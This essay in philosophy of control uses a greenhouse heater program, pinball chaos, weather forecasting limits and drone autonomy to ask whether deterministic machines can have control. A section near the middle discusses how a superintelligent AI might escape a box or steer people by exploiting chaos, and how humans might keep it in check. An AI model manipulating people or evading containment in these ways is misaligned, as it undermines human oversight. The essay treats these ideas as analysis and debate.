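John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), distinguish two kinds of control that the consequence argument tends to conflate. Regulative control is the power both to do something and to do otherwise. Guidance control means acting through a process that is one's own and that responds to reasons, whether or not one could have done otherwise. In one of Fischer's examples, a learner turns right in a car with dual controls. The instructor does nothing, but would have steered the car to the right if the learner had tried to go anywhere else. She has guidance control of the car even though she could not have made it go elsewhere.

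The example derives from a story Harry Frankfurt published in 1969. Jones deliberates and acts for his own reasons. Black, who can interfere with Jones's brain, is watching and would step in if Jones were about to do anything Black didn't want. Jones does exactly what Black wants, so Black never interferes. Jones seems as responsible as he would have been without Black there, although he apparently had no alternative.

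A grower could build such a case. On the night of a hard frost, she doesn't fully trust the planning program, so she fits a backup device between it and the heater. At ten, the backup will let an "on" command through but change an "off" command to "on". The program calculates that heat is needed and sends "on", so the backup does nothing. The heater would have run at ten either way, but it ran because of the program's calculation. The program had guidance control of the heater without regulative control, at least if we set aside whether the calculation was its own.

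Critics of Frankfurt point out that the program still has an alternative, because it could have sent "off" even though the heater would have come on anyway. The grower can remove that alternative too, in a way that nobody can with Jones. Since the program is deterministic, the backup can predict its output by running a copy on the same inputs a minute early. If the copy sends "off", the backup lowers the weight the program gives to fuel costs, so the program itself sends "on". But an incompatibilist will answer that the copy predicts the program reliably only because the program is deterministic, so the program had no alternatives even before anyone fitted the backup.

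The philosopher Kadri Vihvelin, objecting from the other side, says that Black could take away Jones's ability to do otherwise but never does, so Jones keeps it, though he is always at risk of losing it. By the same reasoning, a program with an idle backup keeps its ability to do otherwise. These objections cast doubt on whether Frankfurt removed every alternative, which philosophers have debated for more than fifty years. Even if the objections are right, a night when the program runs the heater differs from a night when the backup does.

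The backup does affect the program's control over the longer run. If the grower forgot to remove it, it would also turn the heater on at ten on mild nights, so the greenhouse would sometimes overheat and the program's success rate over the year would fall. On the night of the frost, however, the program exercised its control as fully as it would have without the backup.

Fischer and Ravizza test whether a process responds to reasons by holding the process constant and varying the reasons, as Shepherd holds an intention constant and varies the circumstances. They require the process to recognise reasons in a regular and intelligible pattern, and to act on a good reason to do otherwise in at least one possible case. Alfred Mele objects that one case is too few. A man with a dread of open spaces might leave his house only if it were on fire, and we would hesitate to say that he controls his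 staying at home on ordinary days. Fischer and Ravizza reply that a process which can react to one reason can react to any. A success rate avoids this dispute because it measures how many good reasons would move the man, and his rate would be very low.

Since Fischer and Ravizza want to explain moral responsibility, they also require some of the reasons to be moral. The planning program responds to temperatures, forecasts and the cost of fuel, but would not respond to a report that the heat was making a worker ill. It can therefore guide a heater but could not be morally responsible for anything. The AI agent can at least take in such a report, though only tests would show how regularly it acts on one. Both results would be the same whether or not determinism is true.

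### What "could have done otherwise" might mean

Many people are unwilling to give up alternatives, and several accounts of "could" make alternatives compatible with determinism. Lewis and the linguist Angelika Kratzer suggested that "can" means "compatible with the relevant facts", and that the context determines which facts are relevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a native Estonian speaker who can speak Finnish, in the sense that she would learn it quickly, but who can't speak it if you need an interpreter today. An incompatibilist counts the whole past and all the laws as relevant, and in a deterministic world only one act is compatible with those. The other accounts hold fewer facts fixed, so more than one act can be possible.

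Dennett's account starts from what he calls local fatalism. If a man jumps off a bridge and regrets it halfway down, nothing he thinks will change where he lands. Fatalism is true of him at that place and time. Determinism doesn't put everyone in his position, because what people do usually depends on what they think. The planning program is in a position similar to the man's if the heater has broken, since no schedule will warm the greenhouse, but on an ordinary night the temperature depends on its calculation. List notes that Dennett and Christopher Taylor also defended a broad sense of "possible" that includes circumstances similar to the actual ones.

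John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, wanted an account that engineers could use. In a 1969 paper, he and Patrick Hayes proposed, in effect, a test in which someone cuts the wires that carry a machine's outputs and feeds in signals by hand, leaving everything else alone. The machine can bring about a result if some sequence of signals would bring it about. The thermostat can't cool the greenhouse on a hot afternoon, because no signal to the heater will do that. But the test ignores what happens inside the machine, so it implies that even the timer can keep the greenhouse at 20 °C through a frost, though it never would. In later papers on free will for robots, McCarthy therefore described an agent that works out the consequences of several actions and chooses the action with the best ones. Each step can be deterministic. The planning program works this way, but the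 timer and the thermostat don't.

Gary Drescher, in *Good and Real* (2006), and Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a 2008 essay on what "could" means, argue that the things an agent could do are the options it evaluates before it reaches a decision. At ten o'clock, the planning program computes what would happen if the heater came on at once, if it came on at eleven, and so on. On this account, "the program could have waited until eleven" means that the program compared this schedule with others and would have carried it out if that schedule had scored best. Only one schedule was ever going to score best, but the program had no way to find out which without comparing them.

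This account and McCarthy's test can give different answers. If the heater has failed and the program has no sign of it yet, its search will still include schedules that warm the greenhouse at ten, and in the search sense it could have chosen any of them. The wire-cutter test shows that it could not have warmed the greenhouse. Assessing a machine's control requires both senses, because the search sense explains why it is reasonable to compare options even if determinism is true, and the wire-cutter sense shows what difference the chosen option could make.

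Van Inwagen would accept neither as an answer to his argument. He insists that both sides use "able" as ordinary people use it when they deliberate and believe that each of their options is open to them. An option on a list need not be open in that sense. A compatibilist can reply that people don't usually have the entire state of the universe in mind when they deliberate. There seems to be no agreed way to decide what they mean by "able".

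### Possibility at the level of agents

List agrees with the incompatibilists that free will requires alternative possibilities, but he looks for them at a particular level of description. One can describe a machine in fine detail, by the states of its circuits, or coarsely, by its goals and beliefs. The coarse description may leave open possibilities that the fine one rules out.

A toy model shows how this can happen. Two repair firms have each quoted the greenhouse agent €900 for a repair on Thursday. In the coarse state M, the agent has the goal of getting the heater repaired and represents the two offers as equally good. Two exact states of the chips, *a* and *b*, both count as M. They differ only by a rounding error of the kind that can tip a near tie between two tokens. Under the machine's rules, each exact state has a single successor.

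| Exact state now | Coarse state now | Exact state next | Coarse state next |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | M | *c* | The agent books the first firm |
| *b* | M | *d* | The agent books the second firm |

If *f* takes each exact state to its only successor, then *f*(*a*) = *c* and *f*(*b*) = *d*. But someone who knows only that the agent is in M can't work out which firm it will book, because M has two possible successors. A system can therefore be deterministic when described in fine detail and indeterministic when described coarsely, and List argues that only the coarse description matters for choice.

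An incompatibilist will say that the agent was in one exact state, perhaps *a*, and that from *a* it could only book the first firm. On this view, the second possibility appeared only because our description left out information, and even a roulette wheel has many possible outcomes if we describe it coarsely enough. List replies that a system has alternatives only if we explain it clearly better by treating it as an agent that makes choices. A thermostat doesn't qualify, and neither does a chess computer, because we can explain it without mentioning choice, as a rule that takes each position on the board to the next. The planning program would probably fail for the same reason. For Drescher and Yudkowsky, by contrast, the search in a chess computer is enough to justify saying "could".

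A further weakness of the toy model is that the agent's choice of firm depends on a rounding error, and so perhaps on which other requests the server was handling. The agent has an alternative, but it doesn't seem to control which firm it books. Now suppose that the second firm asks €3,000, and that every exact state in which the agent represents the offers correctly leads it to book the first. If M includes all of that, M has only one successor, and the alternative disappears just when the agent has a good reason for its choice.

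List would not accept that a good reason removes an alternative. Martin Luther supposedly told his judges that he could "do no other" than stand by his criticism of the Church. List thinks Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do. The toy model can fit this case only if M leaves out Luther's values, or at least their strength. The number of alternatives then depends on how much of the agent's psychology the coarse state includes. The coarse description leaves alternatives open but does not by itself give the agent control. List also requires that an agent's intentions make the difference to what it does. That requirement, which belongs with the question of what inside a machine does the controlling, has to exclude choices that depend on a rounding error.

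### Why chance does not help

If determinism threatens control, one might hope to restore control by making some events random. But acting at random makes the thermostat less reliable, and we can work out by how much from its score of 96 typical days out of 100. Suppose that once a day it has a 20 per cent chance of acting wrongly, turning the heater off when it should turn it on or the reverse, and that one such mistake spoils the day. Its expected score falls to

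0.8 × 96 ≈ 77

If the thermostat must act correctly three times a day, with a separate 20 per cent chance of error each time, its score is about 0.8³ × 96, or 49 days. With ten actions a day, it is about 10. Random errors might occasionally help on the four days when the thermostat would otherwise have failed, but even if every error on those days prevented a failure, they would add less than one day to the score of 77.

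A strictly deterministic fault can do as much damage as a random one. If a worn contact sticks on every fifth day, whatever the weather, the thermostat again scores about 77. Its degree of control depends on how often it does the wrong thing, not on whether chance or mechanism causes the errors. Chance is harmless if it only picks between equally good options, such as two repair firms charging the same price, but it still doesn't add to the agent's control.

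Van Inwagen faces this problem himself, since he believes in free will and thinks it requires indeterminism. According to *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism* (2012), he named it the *Mind* argument after the journal that often published it, and the argument is that if an act happens by chance, its supposed agent doesn't control it. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares an undetermined choice to the spin of a roulette wheel inside one's brain.

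Robert Kane replies that a choice can have causes that make it probable without making it certain. If I want to go home for some reasons and stay for others, and I go, then my reasons for going caused my choice, even though I might have stayed. Unlike the spin of a roulette wheel, either outcome would be something I did for a reason of my own. But suppose two people have exactly the same reasons with exactly the same strength, and one goes home while the other stays. Nothing about either of them explains the difference. Kane has shown that indeterminism need not destroy control, but not that it adds any.

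Other incompatibilists appeal to agent causation, the idea that a person can cause a choice directly, without any event in the person causing it. Roderick Chisholm wrote that each of us, in acting, is "a prime mover unmoved". If people have this power, the choice is not random, because the person settles it. Many philosophers find the idea incoherent because they can't see how a person could cause something at a given moment except through some change or state in the person at that moment. Van Inwagen himself doubts that agent causation would give the agent control over an undetermined event.

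### The case against anyone's control

Some philosophers think that we lack the control we care about whether or not determinism is true. Galen Strawson gives the most general argument for this view. He argues that you act as you do because of the way you are, so to be ultimately responsible for an act, you would have to be responsible for the way you are, at least in the respects that led to it. That would require you to have chosen earlier to be that way, but you would have made that choice because of the way you were then. The regress has no end, and if chance played a part, luck would have made you what you are.

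Derk Pereboom argues that if earlier events determine our choices, we are not the ultimate source of them. If our choices are partly a matter of chance, nothing about the agent settles which one occurs when the reasons leave two open. Agent causation would solve the problem, but Pereboom thinks what we know of physics makes it unlikely that we have this power. He concludes that nobody deserves praise or blame simply for having acted well or badly.

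In *Determined* (2023), the neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky traces the causes of a single act. He asks why certain neurons fired, then works back through what the person saw and smelled in the minutes before, their hormone levels that morning, their adolescence, childhood and time in the womb, and the genes and culture they inherited. None of these was under the person's control, and he argues that together they leave no room for free will. He challenges believers in free will to identify a neuron that acted independently of this history.

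These are powerful arguments about desert. Anyone who wants to punish criminals because they ultimately made themselves what they are has to answer Strawson, and it is hard to see how. Compatibilists usually reply that nobody makes anything from scratch, not even a garden or a dinner, and that people do partly remake themselves in this ordinary sense. Strawson can accept that and still say it isn't enough for the kind of blame he means.

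These arguments prove less about control. The sceptics assume that a person must control the sources of her aims for her actions to be truly up to her. But the thermostat can hold the greenhouse at 20 °C even though it did not choose that temperature. If we extended Strawson's requirement to control in general, we could no longer say that a sober driver controls her car better than a drunk one, since neither controls the sources of her aims. Sapolsky's history of the act would help to explain the difference between the two drivers rather than count against it. The sceptics' arguments do matter to anyone who asks whether a machine is in control in order to find out whom to blame, because they imply that neither the machine nor its maker would deserve blame in the deepest sense.

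### Whether people and machines stand or fall together

Anyone who holds that nothing subject to causal determinism can control anything must deny control to people as well as machines, since determinism would apply to both. This conclusion is conditional, so it doesn't show that either has control, and it doesn't rule out other reasons for denying control to machines.

Incompatibilists often argue that if determinism is true, we are like puppets, wind-up toys or robots, and that since those lack free will, so do we. The Stanford Encyclopedia answers that sharing a feature doesn't make two things alike in every relevant respect, and that simple robots lack minds. A compatibilist can use this answer to credit people with control while denying it to robots. On that view, determinism doesn't rule out control, and the only reason to deny it to a machine is that the machine lacks a mind.

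Even if causal determinism is compatible with control, someone might object that machines run deterministic programs, while people seldom repeat themselves exactly. This difference does not clearly rule out control in machines. People are never in exactly the same state twice, so their variety is no evidence that they would respond differently if they were. It is also unclear why repetition should count against control. A doctor who gave different advice to two patients alike in every respect would not have more control over their treatment than a colleague who gave both the right advice.

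The real way out is to hold that human choices are undetermined and machines' outputs are determined. Believing in an immaterial soul is not enough, because a soul might obey deterministic laws of its own. Appealing to quantum physics is not enough either, because if some physical events happen by chance, they can happen in a chip as well as in a brain. A programmer could have the greenhouse agent draw its random numbers from radioactive decay instead of generating them from a seed. If indeterminism were all that people had and machines lacked, that change would remove the difference. Kane's account also requires the agent's reasons to be among the causes of the choice. But if an agent has anything that deserves to be called reasons, the programmer could have those reasons set the probability of each choice and let the decay settle which one is made.

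Agent causation can distinguish people from machines if people have this power and machines don't. This position is consistent, and the symmetry claim can't refute it. But its defenders still have to give grounds for thinking that people have the power, and explain why a machine that deliberates over the same options and gives the same reasons must lack it. They can't explain this by saying that machines are deterministic, because the machine with the radioactive source isn't.

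## What physical limits do to control

Even if determinism leaves room for control, a controller has to work by physical means. Sensors have limited precision, signals take time to arrive, heaters have a maximum output, and calculations use time and energy. Some conclude that these limits would leave even a superintelligent machine, one far more capable than any person, with little more power than we have. Others assume that enough intelligence would overcome the limits.

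### Chaos and the pinball calculation

In a chaotic system, a small uncertainty about the present grows exponentially until it ruins any forecast. Heninger (2023) works through an example in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, written for the research group AI Impacts. Three disks of radius R stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless pinball table, at least a distance L apart, and a ball bounces between them without losing speed.

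Imagine two balls that approach a disk on parallel paths a tiny distance d₀ apart. Because the disk is curved, they hit it at points where its surface faces in slightly different directions. Those directions differ by an angle of at least d₀/R, and reflection doubles the difference. By the time the balls have crossed the gap to the next disk, the distance between them is

d₁ ≥ (2L/R) d₀

With R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, the uncertainty grows at least fivefold with every bounce. If it starts at 10^-10 m, about the width of an atom, it reaches 1 cm after

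n = ln(10^8) / ln 5 ≈ 11.4 bounces

After the twelfth bounce it is 2.4 cm, more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should hit a disk in the centre might miss it.

Better instruments help little. Measuring the ball's position to 0.1 mm allows a forecast of about three bounces, and measuring it a million times more precisely adds fewer than nine. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle would allow a precision of roughly 10^-17 m for an 80-gram steel ball moving at a metre per second, so Heninger overstates the principle when he says it rules out any precision finer than an atom's width. But even a precision of 10^-17 m would extend the forecast to only about 21 bounces, and the atoms in the disks jiggle by much more than that distance anyway.

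Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue from such cases in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that chaos would limit what a machine could predict, even if it had unlimited cognitive ability, because it would still have to obey the laws of physics. It could often predict the statistics of chaotic motion, such as how often the ball visits each disk, but in some systems the statistics themselves change unpredictably. They also think that chaos in the brain probably makes some human behaviour unpredictable, which would make it harder for a machine to gain precise, long-term control over people. They admit that nobody knows whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic.

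### How far ahead anyone can forecast the weather

The weather is the best-known chaotic system, and the traditional estimate is that nobody will ever forecast it in detail more than about two weeks ahead. Physics Today (2024) explains why finer computer models might not help. Suppose a model that divides the atmosphere into boxes can forecast seven days ahead. Halving the size of the boxes adds three and a half days, halving it again adds half as much, and so on:

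(1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) × 7 = 14 days

Each further gain in precision extends a weather forecast by less, because errors in the atmosphere grow fastest at the smallest scales. In pinball, by contrast, every fivefold gain in precision makes one more bounce predictable. Selz and Craig's *Can AI‐Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* describes physics-based simulations in which tiny errors grow quickly where warm air rises and clouds form, and affect even the largest weather patterns after about two weeks.

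Other physics-based studies give slightly longer limits, such as 17 days in the middle latitudes and over 20 in the tropics. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) poses a bolder challenge. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, Vonich and Hakim repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions given to GraphCast, an AI weather model, until its forecast matched the recorded weather as closely as possible. This cut the error at ten days by 86% on average. In 61 more precise runs, the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and kept some detectable skill for 33.

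Forecasters can't use this method because it requires knowing the weather in advance. Some of the adjustments also compensated for GraphCast's faults. When Vonich and Hakim fed the adjusted starting conditions to another AI model, Pangu-Weather, its error at four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Even so, they argue that such long forecasts would be hard to explain unless the real atmosphere were at least this predictable at large scales.

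AI weather models may make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that these models lack the explosive growth of tiny errors because their training data leave out small, fast motions. They compared versions of Pangu-Weather that step forward 24 hours at a time with versions that take shorter steps. In the one-hour version, tiny errors grew much more like they do in physics-based simulations, and the useful forecast shrank from 9.3 days to 2.0. Part of that drop may come from the larger number of steps, since each can add an error. The finding is a reason not to treat 33 days as established, though it doesn't refute Vonich and Hakim, who compared their forecasts with records of real weather.

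The longest estimate of how far ahead weather can be predicted is 129 days, give or take seven. According to Physics World's *How far ahead can we predict the weather?*, Zoltan Toth and Wei Zhang obtained it by calculating how long sunlight takes to replace all the energy in the atmosphere. They regard it as an upper limit, and nobody knows how to get close to it. Today's forecasts reach about 14 days ahead, and the true limit is still disputed.

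These limits hardly affect the greenhouse. The planning program looks only a day ahead. The AI agent has to budget for a whole year and can't predict whether there will be a frost on 10 January, but it can use records of past winters to decide how much fuel to buy.

### Why failing to predict is not failing to control

Heninger goes further, arguing that without predictions nobody can plan a strategy that works consistently. But he also describes how professional pinball players avoid the chaotic parts of the table by catching the ball on a flipper and sending it up a ramp that returns it to them. In a discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* on LessWrong, a forum much concerned with AI, a reviewer accepted the mathematics but rejected the conclusion about skill. The reviewer quoted the writer Gwern, who says professionals can go for days without losing a ball.

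Heninger's calculation assumes that nobody touches the ball after launch. Suppose instead that a controller can measure the ball's position and nudge it after every bounce. A result in control theory, the data-rate theorem, gives the least information it needs. Let W be the width of the range in which the ball's path might lie. Each bounce multiplies W by k. A nudge can move the whole range sideways but can't narrow it, because only information does that. A message of B bits distinguishes 2^B cases, so it can cut the range to 1/2^B of its width at best. The uncertainty shrinks from one bounce to the next only if

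k / 2^B < 1, or B > log₂ k

For k = 5, any controller, however intelligent, needs more than about 2.3 bits per bounce on average. With two bits, the range still grows by a quarter at each bounce, and with three it shrinks to five-eighths of its size. Girish Nair and Robin Evans, and separately Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter, proved general versions of the theorem in 2004. Even with enough bits, the controller fails if its nudges are too weak.

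To forecast 100 bounces to within a centimetre, one would have to know the starting position to about 10^-72 m, which is far smaller than an atomic nucleus. Forecasting and controlling the 100 bounces each take about 232 bits of information, but a forecaster needs all of it at the start, whereas a controller can collect it a little at a time with an ordinary sensor.

The information also has to arrive quickly. At a metre per second, the ball crosses a 5 cm gap in a twentieth of a second. A person takes about a fifth of a second to react, by which time the ball has bounced four times and an error of 0.1 mm has grown 625-fold, to about 6 cm. A camera and motor that reacted within one bounce would face an error of half a millimetre. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion argues that speed can therefore make up for poor prediction and weak intervention. The commenter's example is a fusion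 reactor, where fast and fairly simple control systems contain hot plasma that would otherwise escape within milliseconds.

Chaos can even make control cheaper, as Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed in 1990. Their method fits a simple model of an insect population, in which x is this year's population as a fraction of the maximum possible and r is a growth rate:

next x = r x (1 − x)

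When r is 3.9, the population varies chaotically from year to year. If it were exactly 0.7436, it would stay there, but any deviation from this balance point nearly doubles every year. Suppose the population reaches 0.750. Left alone, it would be 0.731 the next year, about twice as far from the balance point. If a manager raises r to 3.964 for that year, perhaps by providing a little more food, the population will be 0.743 instead. This adjustment of less than 2% almost eliminates the deviation, and the next adjustment can be smaller.

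The manager only has to wait until the chaos brings the population close to the balance point, then make a small correction every year. But small corrections can hold the population only in patterns that the system could follow by itself. To keep it at 0.5, the manager would have to change r drastically, because with r at 3.9 a population of 0.5 jumps to 0.975.

Some unstable systems can be stabilised without feedback. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence*, a reply to the argument from chaos, mentions that rapid vibration can hold a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another) upright. This doesn't violate the data-rate theorem, because the vibration changes the system so that small errors shrink instead of growing, which leaves nothing for feedback to stabilise. Similarly, a grower can insulate the greenhouse to weaken every cold spell before the heater has to respond.

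### Enough responses, power and time

Ashby's law of requisite variety, from *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), applies even to a controller with perfect information and explains why the thermostat fails on hot days. In its simplest form, the law covers cases where, for any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. The number of different outcomes is then at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses.

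Suppose the hour hand of a clock may start at any of the twelve hours, and a controller wants it at 12. The controller can see the hand but can only leave it alone or move it forward by one or two hours, so it can bring the hand to 12 only from 10, 11 or 12. At best, it can make sure that the hand always ends at 3, 6, 9 or 12. Twelve starting positions and three responses leave at least 12/3 = 4 outcomes, because the controller must use the same response for at least four starting positions, and moving four different positions by the same amount leaves them different. Greater intelligence can't reduce the four outcomes to three, but a controller that could move the hand by any number of hours could always bring it to 12.

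A controller does not need a separate response for everything that can go wrong, though people who forget the condition sometimes conclude that it does. The thermostat responds in the same way to an open door, a cracked pane and a cold wind. A controller also needs fewer responses if the grower would be content with any of several outcomes.

Energy sets another limit. Suppose the greenhouse loses 400 watts for every degree it is warmer than the air outside, and the heater produces at most 10,000 watts. The heater can keep the greenhouse at most 25 degrees warmer than its surroundings. If it stays at −10 °C outside for long enough, the greenhouse will fall to 15 °C, whatever is operating the heater. The planning program could delay the fall by heating in advance. The agent could have paid for insulation in the summer. If that cut the loss to 300 watts per degree, the same heater would cope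 with frosts down to about −13 °C.

Computing power is limited too. If the heater can be on or off and the vents open or closed, there are four settings for each hour and 4^24, or about 280 trillion, possible schedules for a day. A computer that checked a million schedules per second would need about nine years. One a million times faster would finish in under five minutes, but it would need about 2.5 billion years to check every schedule for two days. Intelligence helps a great deal, because a good programmer can write a program that doesn't check every schedule. If two partial schedules lead to the same temperature at noon, the program can discard the one that has used more fuel.

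### Whether a good controller needs a model

Many people take the title of Roger Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, to mean that anything that controls a system well must contain a representation of how the system works. If that were true, a machine could control only what it understood.

The theorem is much weaker. It concerns a regulator whose response, together with the state of the system, determines the outcome. Conant and Ashby call a regulator good if it keeps variation in the outcomes, measured by entropy, as low as possible. They prove that the simplest such regulators always respond to the same state in the same way, because varying the response either makes the outcomes more varied or achieves nothing. They use "model" to mean only this fixed pairing of states with responses. A street lamp that comes on whenever it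 gets dark therefore counts as a model of the daylight, though nothing in it represents the sun.

Critics have often complained that the proof establishes less than the title claims. John Wentworth argued in 2021 that the theorem doesn't show the need for an internal model in the usual sense, and that low entropy is a strange measure of success. A system that kept the greenhouse at exactly 45 °C would have the lowest possible entropy, even though the heat would kill the plants. He proved a stronger version for a regulator that has to store information before it learns which of many goals it must pursue. The stored information must reflect how probable each state of the system is. This is closer to what people normally mean by a model, but the result depends on the variety of goals, so it doesn't cover a thermostat, which has only one.

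Where a model does help, it need not be detailed. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained AI models on a simplified mathematical atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Models given only the slow variables, at widely spaced moments, predicted those variables about seven times more accurately than models given everything. They had learned the average effect of the fast variables without learning to amplify small errors in them. A controller that only has to manage the slow variables could do better with the cruder model.

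### Neither powerless nor unlimited

The argument that physics would make a superintelligent machine powerless would imply that people are powerless too. As *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* points out, people also live among chaotic systems and still carry out plans. It is possible that humans have already found nearly all the predictable structure in the world and left little for a machine to exploit, but chaos theory does not show this, and it would also imply that human science is almost finished.

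Intelligence doesn't remove the limits either. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes a kind of story in which an AI shut in a box says something that slightly changes your tone of voice with the next person you meet, starting a chain of events that the AI foresaw but no human could understand. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* similarly calls chaotic systems "steerable", because anyone who knows their state and laws well enough can direct them with a very weak influence.

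But chaos also amplifies every other weak influence. Moving the pinball by the width of an atom can shift it by 2.4 cm twelve bounces later, and an unnoticed tremor of the same size can do the same. The AI's remark might cause the outcome it wanted, as Frankie's swing with his eyes shut caused a home run. But if a passing lorry or a bad night's sleep would have produced a different outcome, the AI had almost no control in Shepherd's sense. Other people also have aims, and may correct a disturbance before it grows.

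Chaos in the brain protects a person much less against an AI that can keep talking to them than against one that makes a single remark. Like the persuader who watches each reaction, an AI that stays in contact can adjust as it goes, so it does not need to foresee the whole conversation. Another commenter notes that control over a chaotic system lapses when contact ends, and suggests that, if human minds are chaotic in this way, a nature retreat might be enough to remove a machine's influence.

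How much a machine can control depends heavily on what it can observe and do, and for how long. One participant in the pinball discussion compares this to Go, a board game in which the weaker player can start with extra stones. Even an infinitely intelligent player would lose to an average one with enough extra stones, so the participant concludes that people can keep machines in check by limiting their information and their means of acting. Another replies that a machine only has to outperform people, not overcome the limits of physics, and that many people are giving machines as many advantages as they can.

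## Whether a machine's control belongs to its makers

People write a machine's program, choose its goal, and decide what it can observe and operate. Many conclude that any control the machine seems to have really belongs to the people who made these choices.

### Lovelace's remark and Turing's reply

The best-known statement of the view that a machine's control belongs to its makers comes from Ada Lovelace's 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. People who repeat the second remark usually add the word "only", which turns it into a claim that the engine could do nothing else.

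Alan Turing replied in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that machines often surprised him, mostly because he hadn't calculated carefully enough what they would do. He thought people overlook this because they assume that knowing a set of facts means immediately knowing everything that follows from it. The engineer who wrote the greenhouse's planning program may know every line of it and still not know whether the heater will be on at ten o'clock on 12 January.

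Surprise is weak evidence of control, though, because a loose roof tile can surprise the builder who laid it without controlling anything. Turing gave a better reply in his proposal for a learning machine. He wrote that its teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it, which makes it strange to claim that the machine can do only what we know how to order it to do. Language models fit this description because their developers choose the training text and procedure, but the procedure sets billions of numbers that nobody picked individually.

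Arthur Samuel wrote a program that learned to play draughts better than he did. Yet in a 1960 reply to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, he insisted that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or are derived from them by rules the programmer laid down. Samuel may have been right about where the intentions come from, but a machine can control something without originating its intentions. A thermostat that holds a greenhouse at 20 °C controls the temperature because its makers built it to do so.

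### Designing, instructing and steering

Someone can design or train a system, give it a task, or steer it while it runs. Any of these can look like "control by the makers", but they give different results under Dennett's definition, by which A controls B if A can bring B into whichever of B's normal states A wants.

Suppose a software engineer writes the planning program, sells it to the grower and hears nothing more of it. She could have given more weight to fuel costs or allowed wider swings in temperature, so she had a good deal of control over how the program responds to any forecast. But she can't put the heater into whichever state she wants on 12 January, because she doesn't know that night's weather and can't send a command. She could have written a line that turns the heater on at ten that night whatever the forecast, but then the program would have worked like a timer at that moment.

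The grower gives the program its task by entering 20 °C. If she enters 18 °C instead, the air settles at 18 °C, so she controls the temperature. But she doesn't control when the heater runs, and she usually doesn't know when it does.

She can also steer by overriding the program from her phone. While she watches the readings and sends commands, she controls the heater and the program doesn't. If she leaves the override alone but would notice trouble and step in, she still has some control, since the definition concerns what she is able to do. She can't step in while she is asleep.

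The total amount of control can grow, so the program can gain control without leaving the grower with less. When the grower in the greenhouse example replaced the timer with the planning program, she gave up control over exactly when the heater ran, but her degree of control over the temperature across the whole year rose from 0.2 to 0.9 on the invented scores.

The makers of an AI agent can be in a much stronger position than the engineer. A company that runs the agent on its own servers can train it, write standing instructions for it, read the record of what it does, and change it or switch it off. This control comes from continuing access to the agent rather than from having built it, since a thief who stole the company's passwords could have much the same control.

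### Moving the pilot on board

Dennett contrasts remote control with autonomy. In his thought experiment with Frankish, a drone pilot's work moves on board the drone one function at a time. The drone doesn't need a tiny pilot inside watching a screen because, as Dennett points out, the brain does the same work for the body by using the senses on the outside world, without an inner screen.

The philosopher Lisa Bortolotti, who spoke at the same 2019 symposium as Dennett and Frankish, reports in *Growing Autonomy (2)* (2019) that their drone develops from a "Recogniser" into a "Regulator", then a "Reporter" and finally a "Ruminator". The Recogniser has sensors, detectors for particular features, and controllers that combine several inputs. The controllers' outputs compete to operate the motors and other equipment, and the engineers send the drone out and review its performance. Some of the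 Recogniser's reasons for acting come from the engineers' design and others evolve, but it can't learn to recognise anything new. The Regulator can, because it can generate new detectors and controllers, and it monitors its own responses. The Ruminator interprets signals it has produced itself, and Dennett and Frankish hold that this makes it conscious of its own picture of the world.

They devised the sequence to explain consciousness as well as autonomy, so it doesn't mark when control passes to the drone. One way to find out is to cut the radio link at each stage and see which disturbances the drone still corrects. With nothing on board, the drone becomes as ballistic as a bullet. If only the balancing is on board, it recovers from a gust but flies into a crane in its way. If it can also detect obstacles and plan routes, it flies round the crane but still takes its parcel to the old address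 of a customer who has moved. So the drone gains control in stages, first of its balance and later of its route, and it may never control who receives the parcel. These results don't depend on whether the Ruminator is conscious.

Cutting the link also removes the pilot's override. If a drone plans its own route but a pilot watches it, can override it and can react in time, the pilot still controls the route. Dennett's finished drone, which no agent but itself controls, would have to be free of that override as well.

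Distance can have the same effect as cutting the link. NASA's helicopter Ingenuity flew on Mars from 2021 to 2024. Its longest flight lasted less than three minutes, and a radio signal takes at least three minutes to reach Mars from Earth. Engineers chose each route in advance, so they had considerable control over where it went, but only the helicopter could correct for a gust. On its last flight, it crossed sand with so few visible features that its camera-based navigation failed, and it damaged its rotor blades on landing. The engineers might have prevented this by choosing another route, but they could do nothing once it had taken off.

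### Manipulation arguments

A critic can accept that the drone steers itself but object that engineers designed it to steer as it does. Philosophers have developed this objection most carefully in the case of people, as an argument against compatibilism.

*Agency, Teleological Control and Robust Causation* (Usher, 2018) summarises the four cases in Derk Pereboom's version. In each, Professor Plum kills Ms White for his own advantage, after reasoning that is selfish but sensitive to reasons.

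1. Neuroscientists use radio equipment to influence Plum's thinking from birth. They slightly increase the weight of selfish reasons whenever he deliberates, but none of his desires is irresistible.
2. Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to weigh reasons in an often selfish way. They can't control him directly.
3. Plum is an ordinary human being whose home and community rigorously trained him to reason like this.
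4. Plum is an ordinary human being with a normal upbringing in a deterministic world, and he reasons in the same way.

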